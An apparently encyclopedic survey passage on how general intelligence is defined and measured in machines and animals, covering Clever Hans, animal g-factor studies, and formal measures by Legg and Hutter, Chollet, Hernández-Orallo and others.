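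Percentiles can make an unusually broad set of abilities look average. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the human median in all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample. But if the faculties correlate at 0.5, as mental tests typically do, only about one person in eleven is above the median in all ten. A system that beats the median in everything except social cognition would have a more ordinary human profile, but it would not meet the all-ten standard.

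The two groups also differ over tools. If an assistant writes a note after each conversation and searches its notes before the next one, Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a contortion that hides a missing memory. Burnell and colleagues care about what a system can do, not how it does it, so they would test the assistant with its notes, provided the people in the sample could take notes too. They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, the software that gives it tools and memory, and that looking up historical dates online shows only that a system can search.

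So far the framework is a plan, and its published profiles describe three hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In the company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outsiders to build the missing tests in a competition on the website Kaggle.

### Do human categories fit machines?

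The more serious objection to both frameworks is that psychologists developed these categories by studying people, so they may omit or misdescribe what machines can do. Reddy takes the most extreme position, calling it a category error to apply CHC theory to language models at all, like measuring the "athleticism" of a river by its speed. But that paper contains contradictory results, and some of its premises are doubtful. For example, Reddy claims that language models have perfect recall of whatever is in their context window, but GPT-5.1 scored 61.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 77.0% on one of the benchmarks Fourati lists, which tests recall from long texts.

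A milder version of the objection is harder to dismiss. The category "reading and writing" groups abilities that go together in people but not in GPT-4. The model scored nothing for recognising letters and words, on tasks such as finding the missing letter in "do_r", yet it got full marks for writing and two of the three points for reading comprehension. This profile would be very puzzling in a person, since people learn letters before they can read a document. A language model can have it because it receives text in chunks that are often whole words and doesn't receive the letters separately.

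Raven's matrices are another example. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models do worse than most people when they get the puzzles as pictures, but score 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzles are described in words, which puts them ahead of most people. A low score on matrices suggests weak reasoning in a person with normal sight, but much of these models' difficulty seems to be in seeing the figures. A profile can show this if evaluators present the same problem in both forms, while a single score for matrices would hide it.

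Burnell and colleagues concede that some human faculties may turn out to be irrelevant to machines, and that machines will develop abilities that aren't on the list. Some machines can already perceive their surroundings with laser pulses, for example. Scoring a system only on human abilities may therefore understate what it can do.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend their choice by saying that humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence". Colvin, who wanted to call animals intelligent if they learn by trial and error, might have disputed that. Still, the argument is a good reason to use human abilities as a checklist. If a system matched people on every item, in tasks its developers had not seen, it would be hard to deny that its ability was general, however it worked inside. The argument is less useful when a system fails an item, because a single example cannot show which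 of its features are essential. Someone who had only ever seen birds fly, for instance, might conclude that flight requires feathers.

CHC theory can also miss abilities that everyone has, because factor analysis works on differences between people. If every adult passes a test, the scores don't vary and can't correlate with anything, so the ability behind them never appears as a factor. A machine may lack such universal abilities, such as remembering having met someone yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this by adding questions about things that everyone knows, like the glass bottle. The problem affects Burnell and colleagues less, since they also draw on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients.

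The checklist argument and the blind spot leave open whether a particular category is useful for machines. To find out, researchers would have to compare systems' profiles with what they achieve elsewhere, as psychologists compared IQ scores with grades and job performance. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long projects, and one with poor social understanding to do badly in complicated dealings with people. If this held across many systems, planning and social cognition would be useful categories even for machines that plan and understand people quite differently from the way humans do. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show this.

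## Testing for general intelligence in animals

Psychologists were testing animals' intelligence long before anyone gave a language model an IQ test. A rat cannot define a word or follow spoken instructions, so the tester has to set up a situation, offer a reward and watch what the rat does. Working out why an animal did something is much harder. The standard example of getting this wrong is Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from his questioners.

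### Clever Hans

Hans, a horse owned by the former mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, was famous by 1904. He answered questions by tapping a forefoot. Apparently he could multiply and divide, spell words using a table of letters, recognise musical notes and give the weekday of a date. He also answered strangers when his owner was away, which made fraud unlikely. A commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to horses, watched him and found no tricks.

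The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans more carefully. In *Clever Hans* (1911), he describes asking the same sort of question in two ways, once when the questioner knew the answer and once when nobody present did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
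|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Finding a written word among several placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans also had to see the questioner. Wearing large blinders, he answered correctly in 89% of trials when the questioner was in view, but in only 6% when he certainly could not see the questioner. An earlier pair of blinders had been too small, and in more than a third of the trials with them, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He got 72% of these doubtful trials right. Anyone who assumed he could not see the questioner in them would have concluded that he did not need to.

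Pfungst eventually spotted the cue. People leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and this started Hans tapping. When the count reached the number they expected, they unknowingly raised their heads a little, and Hans stopped about three-tenths of a second later. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20 times. If he stood upright throughout, Hans did not tap at all, whatever the question.

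In any test, the experimenter should ask how else the subject could have got the answer, then rule out that method and see whether the subject still succeeds. The networks that solved matrix puzzles from the answer options alone had used such a method, and machine-learning researchers call these systems "Clever Hans predictors".

Hans had still learned to follow a signal that expert observers missed for months, with bread and carrots as his reward. Colvin would have counted that as intelligence, though it has nothing to do with arithmetic.

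### Telling instinct from adaptation

An animal can also solve a problem by instinct, without adjusting to anything, which is why Colvin did not want a definition that ants and bees would satisfy. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) gives the example of digging wasps, which measure a hole before placing a larva in it together with its prey. A wasp interrupted at any point in this sequence has to start again from the beginning. This suggests that she cannot use what she has just found out, even though her undisturbed routine looks like planning.

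Writers tend to oversimplify this story. It comes from the nineteenth-century observations of the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who moved a wasp's cricket away from her burrow about forty times. Each time, she fetched it back and inspected the burrow again. But wasps in another colony stopped inspecting after two or three rounds and dragged the cricket straight inside. A tester who studied only the first colony would have underestimated the species.

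An automatic behaviour is not necessarily an instinct. Stockton had noted that many habits began as solutions somebody thought out, and Burkart and colleagues make the same point about animals. A skill that an animal learned slowly becomes fast and effortless with practice, and then looks inborn. The researchers therefore recommend looking at how behaviour varies within a species. A skill that every member develops in the same form is probably inherited, whereas one that differs from group to group is more likely to be learned. For example, some apes that grow up among tool users immediately see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from communities without tools do not.

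### Harlow's learning sets

Hans had to respond to the same cue over and over, but in 1949 the American psychologist Harry Harlow published an experiment on whether animals get better at solving new problems. His monkeys worked through 344 problems. In each one, the monkey saw two objects that differed in features such as colour, size and shape, and food was always under the same one. After a number of trials, Harlow replaced both objects with a new pair.

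On the first trial of each problem, the monkey can only guess, but the outcome shows which object has the food under it. The second trial tests whether the monkey uses that information. It should choose the same object again if it found food, and otherwise switch. The monkeys were right on the second trial 52% of the time over the first eight problems, barely better than chance, and more than 90% of the time over the last 112. Harlow called what they had acquired a learning set; others have described it as learning to learn.

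The monkeys could not have improved this way by remembering earlier answers, because the right object in one problem did not predict the right object in the next. In that respect the experiment is closer to Stern's definition than his own quotient was. But all 344 problems were of one kind, and a single rule (stay after a success, switch after a failure) solves every one of them from the second trial on. That rule would take only two lines of code, but the monkeys had to discover it, which is impressive. Testing them on more pairs of objects would not show whether they could discover a different rule.

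### The evidence for a g factor in animals

To find out whether an ability extends beyond one kind of problem, researchers give many animals of one species the same set of tasks and look for a g factor, as Spearman did with people.

The best evidence for general intelligence in animals comes from mice. A standard battery has five tasks, including learning to fear a signal, telling smells apart and finding the way through a maze. According to Burkart and colleagues, a first factor generally explains 30 to 40% of the variation among rodents. Mice that score high on it also do better on tests of attention and working memory, and are better at inferring by exclusion what an unfamiliar item means. Fear, stress and physical ability do not account for the factor.

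Results from great apes are less consistent. One analysis of 106 chimpanzees found no general factor, but it also found none in 105 two-year-old children, so the tests may have been unable to detect one. A later study gave 99 chimpanzees most of the same tasks and found a general factor, which remained stable when 86 of them took the tests again after two years. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* reports that most bird species tested so far show a general factor, as mice do, with song sparrows as an exception.

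It is easy to misread the percentages in this literature, because they depend on the number of tasks. If *k* tasks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component, which these studies usually take as g, explains

share of variance = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

Six completely unrelated tasks thus give 17%, and three such tasks give 33%. Chance correlations raise the figure in small samples, so with a dozen animals and six unrelated tasks it averages more than a third.

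The first four rows below come from Burkart and colleagues' review. The last comes from *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, which tested wild pied babblers, a species of bird.

| Animals | Number tested | Tasks | Variance explained by the first factor | Figure if the tasks were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 56 | 5 | 38% | 20% |
| Rhesus monkeys | 30 | 6 | 48% | 17% |
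| Bowerbirds | 11 | 6 | 44% | 17% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% | 17% |
| Pied babblers | 38 | 3 | 59.5% | 33% |

The babblers have the highest percentage, but only one of the three correlations behind it was statistically significant. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* reports 41% for Australian magpies and describes this as similar to the figure for people. The magpies were tested on only four tasks, so the average correlation between them was at most about 0.22. Four tasks that correlated as strongly as mental tests do in people would have given about 60%. The magpies' one social task also did not share the factor.

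Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, averaged the correlations between scores on different tasks. The mean was 0.185, against 0.45 to 0.50 in people, which they considered fairly weak support for general intelligence in animals. They also cautioned that reducing many scores to one or two factors can give spurious results when researchers do it incorrectly. Even a low average correlation can produce a first factor that explains a sizeable share of the variance in scores, such as 35% for five tasks with a correlation of 0.185.

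Noisy measurement could partly explain why animals' scores on different tests are only weakly related. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* found that pheasants' results were mostly only weakly related even across very similar colour problems. When scores on such similar problems hardly agree, low agreement between different tests is poor evidence that they measure separate abilities.

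Researchers also dispute what the factor is. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, reply to Burkart and colleagues that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait" and reveals nothing about how minds evolved. Burkart and colleagues agree that a factor needs validating before anyone calls it intelligence. They think this validation has gone quite far in mice, where the factor has been linked to attention and reasoning, but has barely begun in primates. Even a validated factor might have a different source in each species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions the proposal that animals complete such test batteries mainly by forming associations, whereas people are more likely to look for rules.

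### Motivation, senses and body

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. Gibbons used to do badly on a test in which an animal has to pull in food tied to a string. In 1967 the American researcher Benjamin Beck raised the strings off the floor, and the gibbons succeeded. Their long hooked hands, which suit swinging from branches, had made it hard to pick up something thin from a flat surface. Rats seem slow to form learning sets when the problems use visual patterns, but they do much better with smells. An animal that has just eaten may also not care about the reward.

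In the 1980s, the British psychologist Euan Macphail argued that nobody had ruled out differences in senses, bodies and appetites as the reason some species score higher than others. He therefore proposed as a null hypothesis (an assumption to keep until evidence forces researchers to drop it) that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence at all. Under this hypothesis, a goldfish is as intelligent as a chimpanzee. He made an exception for humans because they have language.

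Few people find this easy to believe, but it sensibly puts the burden of proof on researchers who claim a difference between species. To reject it, they have to vary the reward, the sense involved and the movement required, and find that one species still fails where another succeeds. Its weakness is that a defender can always suggest an untried variation, so no finite series of failures can fully refute it.

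In the test battery given to chimpanzees and two-year-old children, both groups did equally well on tasks about space, quantity and causes, but the children did better on the social tasks. Human experimenters tested both groups, so the children may have had an advantage on the social tasks because only they were dealing with their own species.

### Universal psychometrics and the generality metric

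If every species needs its own version of a test, the scores no longer have a common scale. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles*, describes what he calls universal psychometrics, a discipline that tries to restore one. He defines it as evaluating the cognitive abilities of any subject, whether human, animal, machine or some combination. The ideal test would suit any subject, fast or slow, and the tester could stop it at any moment. Rewards could replace instructions. He acknowledges that many problems stand in the way of such a test.

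A later proposal is less ambitious and researchers can already use it. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, argue that "general intelligence" mixes up how much a subject can do with how evenly it does it. They separate the two with formulas that need only one subject's results and the difficulty of each task. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the subject solves. Then

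capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 × ∫ h × ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 ÷ spread

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. Spread is zero if the subject solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it, and it grows as successes move from easy tasks to hard ones. Suppose three animals face tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

| Animal | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
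|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| C | Nothing up to difficulty 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

Animals A, B and C have the same capability, and an ordinary average would not distinguish them. Animal A is the most predictable, because anyone who has seen it solve one task knows it can solve every easier one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale the measure so A would score 1, B would score 0 and C would score −1.

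The measure identifies specialists well when applied to old data. On a test of letter series, two simple programs for arithmetic progressions had high capability but less generality than most of the 48 people who took it. They solved hard series of the kind they were written for but failed easy ones of other kinds, much as the Perl program did with IQ tests. In a memory experiment, ten rats had to tell a new smell from as many as 71 earlier ones. Their generality was low because they got a little worse as the smells accumulated and never suddenly failed, which counts against the idea that a rat has a fixed memory capacity. Among 496 people who solved mazes, some individuals were very general even though no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, so individual generality is different from g.

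The figures cannot be compared across experiments, however. On the rescaled measure, orangutans averaged 0.74 on a set of physical problems and people averaged 0.31 on the mazes, but this doesn't mean that orangutans are more general than people. The difficulty of a maze was based on features such as its size, while the difficulty of the orangutans' tasks was based on how the orangutans themselves ranked on them. The result depends on how difficulty is measured, and for many tasks nobody knows the right way to measure it.

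"General" also means something narrower here than it did for Stern, who meant breadth of subject matter. If every task in the set is a maze, an animal that solves all mazes up to a certain difficulty gets a perfect score for generality, even if it can do nothing else. The experiments also measured what the subjects could already do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say the measure could cover learning new skills, but this would require tasks graded by how much exploration and help the learner gets. They leave this to future research.

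### Animal tests for artificial agents

The Animal-AI project gives artificial agents tests that researchers designed for animals. An agent has to reach food in a simulated arena, where walls, ramps and see-through barriers reproduce well-known animal experiments. In some tasks the food disappears behind an obstacle, and the agent has to act as though it were still there. Entrants in a 2019 competition could train their agents in the arena but could not see the test tasks in advance.

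In 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 30 artificial agents with 52 children aged six to ten. The two groups were about equally good at simple navigation. The children were clearly better at making detours, at working out by elimination where food must be, and at keeping track of food they could no longer see. Both groups did badly when they needed a tool.

This design avoids several of Macphail's objections because the children and the agents moved the same simulated body through the same arena. It does not equalise their experience, since a six-year-old has spent years among real walls and hidden objects, whereas most of the agents had learned only in the arena.

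In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues let general-purpose language models steer the agent instead. The models completed some of the tasks without special training, but children still did better. Developers have since released much stronger models, so this result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

### Which of Stern's clauses animals meet

Animals can adjust to new requirements. Harlow's monkeys did so within one family of problems, and Fabre's second colony of wasps may have done so in a small way. There is also some evidence that animals adjust more than their movements. A mouse that works out by exclusion what an unfamiliar item means has reached a conclusion it could not get from the item alone. "General" has the weakest support of the parts of Stern's definition that behaviour can test, because the correlations between tasks are positive on average but low, and most test batteries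 contain only a few tasks.

The word "consciously" in Stern's definition raises a different sort of problem. In some experiments an animal can decline a difficult question and take a small, certain reward instead, and some animals decline more often when they are likely to be wrong. Perhaps they notice their own uncertainty, but they may just as well have learned that certain stimuli seldom lead to food, which requires no awareness. A better experiment can rule out a particular explanation based on learning, but it still records only the animal's behavior, whereas testers can at least ask people what they were aware of.

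Hans sometimes began one tap too many and drew his foot back before it touched the ground. His admirers believed they were seeing him think and notice his mistake, but Pfungst found that he did this when the questioner raised his head a fraction of a second late.

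## Turning adaptability into a formula

The generality metric has so far measured only existing skills, but other researchers have tried to quantify adaptability itself. Stern's definition doesn't specify which new situations count or how much weight each should get, so these researchers have to decide both. Their choices differ so much that a system can rank near the top under one definition and near the bottom under another.

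### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed many experts' definitions into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They avoided a ranking like IQ because one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude.

An agent here is anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone repeatedly tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up each time, keeping both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. The reward is used in place of instructions, as in animal tests.

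Universal intelligence is a weighted sum of the agent's results in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent |
| μ | One environment |
| E | All environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
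| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

K is known as Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A string of a trillion random digits has high complexity, because almost any program that prints them has to contain them.

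Legg and Hutter weight the environments because infinitely many of them can't all count equally. They give simpler ones more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, which is also why 63 is the accepted continuation of 3, 7, 15, 31. This preference can go wrong in a single case. Suppose a questioner points to each of twenty $10 notes in turn and hands it over if the player says yes. A sensible player soon says yes every time. If the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13, a dim player who never noticed the pattern may survive. Legg and Hutter still call the sensible player more intelligent, because the game with the trap takes a longer program to describe than the game without it and so has less weight.

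An example with three environments shows how strong the weighting is. One agent does perfectly in the simplest environment and fails in the other two, while a second agent gets half the possible reward in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Narrow agent's reward | All-round agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 | 0.00098 | 0 | 0.5 |
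| Weighted sum | | | 0.125 | 0.079 |

The narrow agent scores higher. To match it, the all-round agent would need about 80% of the reward in all three environments. This is a problem for a measure that is supposed to reward breadth, though a smaller one in the full sum, where an agent has to do well in a great many fairly simple environments to collect much of the total. But a specialist's score still depends on which environment it specializes in, and an agent that was perfect only in environment C would score 0.001.

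Legg and Hutter use the same weighting to explain why the chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it gets little weight, and Deep Blue would fail to exploit even trivial patterns in other environments. They argue that a very basic learner would score higher. This learner records which reward followed each action in each situation, takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random.

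Better versions of the learner also score higher. One version remembers two steps back, so it can learn that alternating between two actions earns more reward. Another looks two steps ahead. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, the learner gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, none for climbing and a large one for sliding down. The short-sighted learners mostly stay at the bottom, while the one that looks ahead climbs. These comparisons are the best evidence that the formula measures something like adaptability, although they involve only very simple agents.

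### Why nobody can calculate it

No program can calculate K for every environment. Proving that a description is the shortest requires ruling out all shorter programs, but some of them run forever and there is no general method for telling which. A tester can therefore only approximate the sum, using a sample of environments and a substitute for K. One substitute, used in Hernández-Orallo's 1998 test of series, is computable because it counts a program's running time as well as its length.

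Legg and Hutter do not think that a definition also has to work as a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call a sequence random if it has no regularity at all, although nobody can check for every regularity. If randomness were defined as passing a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all, much as Sanghi and Dowe wrote a Perl program that could pass IQ tests without being intelligent.

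The other difficulty is that a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two, but each bit changes an environment's weight by a factor of two. Suppose that on a different machine, environment A takes five bits to describe and environment B takes three. The narrow agent's score falls from 0.125 to 0.031 while the all-round agent's stays at 0.079, so their ranking reverses although neither agent has changed.

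Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of reference machine can change which agent ranks higher. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, and suggest limiting the machine's complexity, but they had found no elegant solution. So Spearman's problem of choosing which points to survey remains, in the more technical form of choosing a reference machine.

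### One test for people and an algorithm

Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would do on their measure of universal intelligence. They pointed out that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might score as high as a person.

In 2011 researchers in Valencia gave humans and AI agents the same test, simplified from a design for a universal test that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) had proposed in *Measuring universal intelligence*. Insa Cabrera's master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), describes the experiment in detail. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) gives a shorter account in English.

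The subject moves among three to nine connected cells. Two other figures, which the researchers call Good and Evil, move around the cells in a repeating pattern. Good leaves a reward where it lands, and Evil leaves a penalty. A subject who works out where Good will go next can move there and collect the reward. The people taking the test saw only neutral symbols on coloured squares, and the instructions did not mention Good or Evil. The test had seven environments and 350 moves in all, and took about twenty minutes.

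The 20 human subjects were doctoral students, researchers and lecturers from one university department. They were compared with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward each action has led to in each situation. Insa Cabrera had chosen the algorithm's two main settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, which gave it some advantage.

Scores could range from −1 to 1, and random moves would average 0. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). Both did worse as the pattern of movements became more complex, though the decline was more consistent for Q-learning.

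Insa Cabrera took it for granted that people are considerably more intelligent than Q-learning, so he concluded that the test had failed. Some of the causes were practical, as most of the people said they had not understood how the exercises worked until halfway through, and the colours of the cells had distracted them. But he mainly suspected the preference for simple environments. People are good at social tasks and at building on what they learned in an earlier exercise, but an environment generated from short random programs is very unlikely to give them a chance to do either.

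This explanation is plausible, and another of his experiments supports it. When he added more agents to the arena without changing the rewards, Q-learning performed worse, because its table treats every new arrangement of agents as a new situation. It could not discover that the added agents were irrelevant. The test of people and Q-learning had no such distraction, so this weakness could not affect the algorithm's score.

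Rejecting the result was reasonable, because psychologists would also distrust a new IQ test that gave professors the same scores as people who fail every other test. The remedy is riskier, because if researchers keep changing the mix of environments until people score highest, the test will again depend on human abilities, which Legg and Hutter wanted a formula to avoid.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

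Q-learning started each exercise with almost no prior knowledge, but a programmer could have built in a rule for following Good. It would then have scored higher without adapting any better. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, centred his criticism of AI testing on this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can "buy" any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

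Chollet used chess to explain why people overlook this. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it through a general ability to learn, and could probably have learned other skills too. He argued that crediting a chess program with its programmers' intelligence confuses the process of intelligence with what that process produces. If intelligence is the process, skill at a single task cannot demonstrate it unless the task is to learn a wide range of new skills.

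His formula therefore relates what a system achieves to what it was given. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × GD ÷ (P + E)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The level of skill the system reaches at the task |
| ω | The value the tester places on that skill |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty: how much of the solution goes beyond what the training examples already supply |
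| P | Priors: relevant information in the system before training starts |
| E | Experience: relevant new information the system receives during training |

The full version also averages over different courses of training. The generalisation difficulty is zero if the simplest rule that fits the training examples also solves the test, since the system then has nothing new to handle.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, one after 10 examples and the other after 10 million. A test of skill alone would rate them equal. For simplicity, assume that each example counts as one unit of experience, each system has priors of 10 units, and the other quantities are 1. The first system then scores 1 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.05. The second scores 1 ÷ (10 + 10,000,000), or about 0.0000001, which is about 500,000 times lower.

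Now suppose the first system needed only 10 examples because its programmers had built in 10 million units of relevant knowledge. Its denominator becomes 10,000,000 + 10, the same as the second system's, so the two systems get the same score. Learning from few examples is therefore not strong evidence of adaptability if the system started with most of the knowledge it needed.

The same reasoning applies to people. A Dutch speaker will usually learn German faster than a Korean speaker will, because much of the vocabulary and grammar is familiar. Chollet's formula corrects for this by counting the Dutch speaker's existing knowledge in the denominator. Colvin worried about unequal opportunities to learn, and the formula deals with this problem more directly than an IQ test can.

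Real cases are much harder to calculate. Chollet counts information, so a near-copy of an example adds nothing for a system that has already absorbed the original. Like Legg and Hutter, he measures information by the length of the shortest program, so his quantities are no more computable than theirs. Nobody knows how much relevant knowledge evolution has built into a newborn child either. Chollet's practical answer was his ARC puzzles, which are meant to require only knowledge close to what people are born with.

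Chollet's formula also depends on which tasks the tester includes. He aimed at a human-like form of intelligence and described human cognition as general only in a limited sense. This focus avoids the odd result of the Valencia experiment, but it means giving up Legg and Hutter's goal of a scale that covers every possible agent.

### Wang's insufficient knowledge and resources

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources" (quoted in Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026, *Pathways to AGI*). Knowledge is insufficient when the system can face a problem it has no ready answer for, and resources are insufficient when it cannot try every possibility before it has to act. An emergency doctor, for example, has to treat a patient before all the test results are back, and another patient may arrive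 at any moment.

Legg and Hutter discussed an earlier version of this definition and called such limits on resources "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if every real system has limited resources anyway, the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

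The rat is a good argument against dividing intelligence by brain size, which Wang does not do. His definition only sets the conditions under which a performance counts as intelligent, and both the rat and the human could meet them. It does not rate a system as more intelligent for using fewer resources.

The two definitions conflict over AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had devised earlier, which has the highest possible universal intelligence. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights them by simplicity, and works through all possible futures. No computer could do this. Legg and Hutter consider AIXI the perfect agent, but by Wang's definition it isn't intelligent, because it never has to work with limited resources.

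AIXI sets an upper limit for the scale, which is useful even if nobody can build it. But an engineer learns little from it about how to cope when there isn't time to consider everything, a problem real systems face constantly. Fletcher and Vu Khan find Wang's definition useful for separating intelligence from stored competence and brute-force calculation. A calculator, for example, outperforms any person at arithmetic but does not adapt to anything. However, Wang's definition contains no number, so it can help us decide whether the calculator is intelligent but not which of two adaptive systems is more intelligent.

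### The Adaptivity Index

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a self-published monograph, proposes something that researchers can count. Developers choose many settings by hand when they prepare a learning system for a task, such as the number of layers in a neural network or how strongly each example changes its weights. These settings are called hyperparameters. The two that Insa Cabrera tuned for Q-learning are examples. Boris Kriuk considers a system adaptive to the extent that it does without such help:

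α = (1 − h ÷ hₘₐₓ) × ρ

Here α is the Adaptivity Index, from 0 to 1, and *h* is the average number of settings that people must choose for each task in the new system. *hₘₐₓ* is the number for a specialised system tuned entirely by hand. ρ is the new system's performance as a share of the specialised system's. All of these refer to a particular range of tasks. If the specialised system needs 50 settings, and the new one needs 5 and performs 95% as well, the index is (1 − 5 ÷ 50) × 0.95 = 0.855.

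Kriuk calls a system flexible if it can do many things when somebody configures it for each, and adaptive if it configures itself. This distinction is useful, and close to the one between the two levels of Detterman's challenge. An office clerk who can handle each new form only after the manager has written out the steps is flexible but not adaptive, because the manager is doing the adapting.

However, the formula does not fully capture the distinction. Kriuk's definition requires a system to perform competitively, keep the same settings from task to task, and reconfigure itself according to what it learns about each task. He included the third condition to exclude a huge system that has absorbed all the tasks in advance and never changes, but the formula contains only the first two. Such a system would therefore get a perfect index of 1 if it needed no settings and performed as well as the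 specialised one.

The index also leaves out how much data a system uses, so Chollet's two learners would get the same score if neither needed tuning. It counts the choice of an entire type of model as one setting, the same as a minor constant. Kriuk calls the measure crude and concedes that developers could game it by fixing their choices earlier, during training. His book reports no experiments, so it remains unknown whether systems with a higher index cope better with unfamiliar tasks.

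### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

All of these proposals except Wang's average over a range of tasks. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think pursuing breadth is a mistake. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they say AI researchers should stop aiming for general intelligence. Their alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is an AI that can learn to surpass people at any important human task, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

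Goldfeder and colleagues first argue that human intelligence is not general. Programs that are not especially hard to write play chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best player in history. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just less bad than others. People evolved to be good at what their survival required, such as walking and recognising objects, and their intelligence feels general to them because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

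Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in 2025 that this confuses general with universal intelligence. They argued that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that even if this were true, it would be irrelevant, because people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

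Neither argument is convincing as it stands. What the brain could learn with unlimited time is weak evidence of its intelligence, because a program that tries one possible solution after another would also solve a great many problems eventually. Legg and Hutter had noted that success in the very long run may take hardly any intelligence. The small share of possible problems that the brain can learn to solve is also a poor measure, because most possible problems have no pattern that anyone could learn. A person who can't predict random digits, for example, isn't defective. A fair count would give more weight to problems with some structure, as Legg and Hutter's formula does.

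Goldfeder and colleagues also reject each of the earlier definitions. They call universal intelligence unfeasible because no finite system can do well in all computable environments. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats the others on average if all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter had answered the second objection in 2007. Their formula does not weight environments equally, so the theorem does not apply. The first objection is right about finite systems, but a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top.

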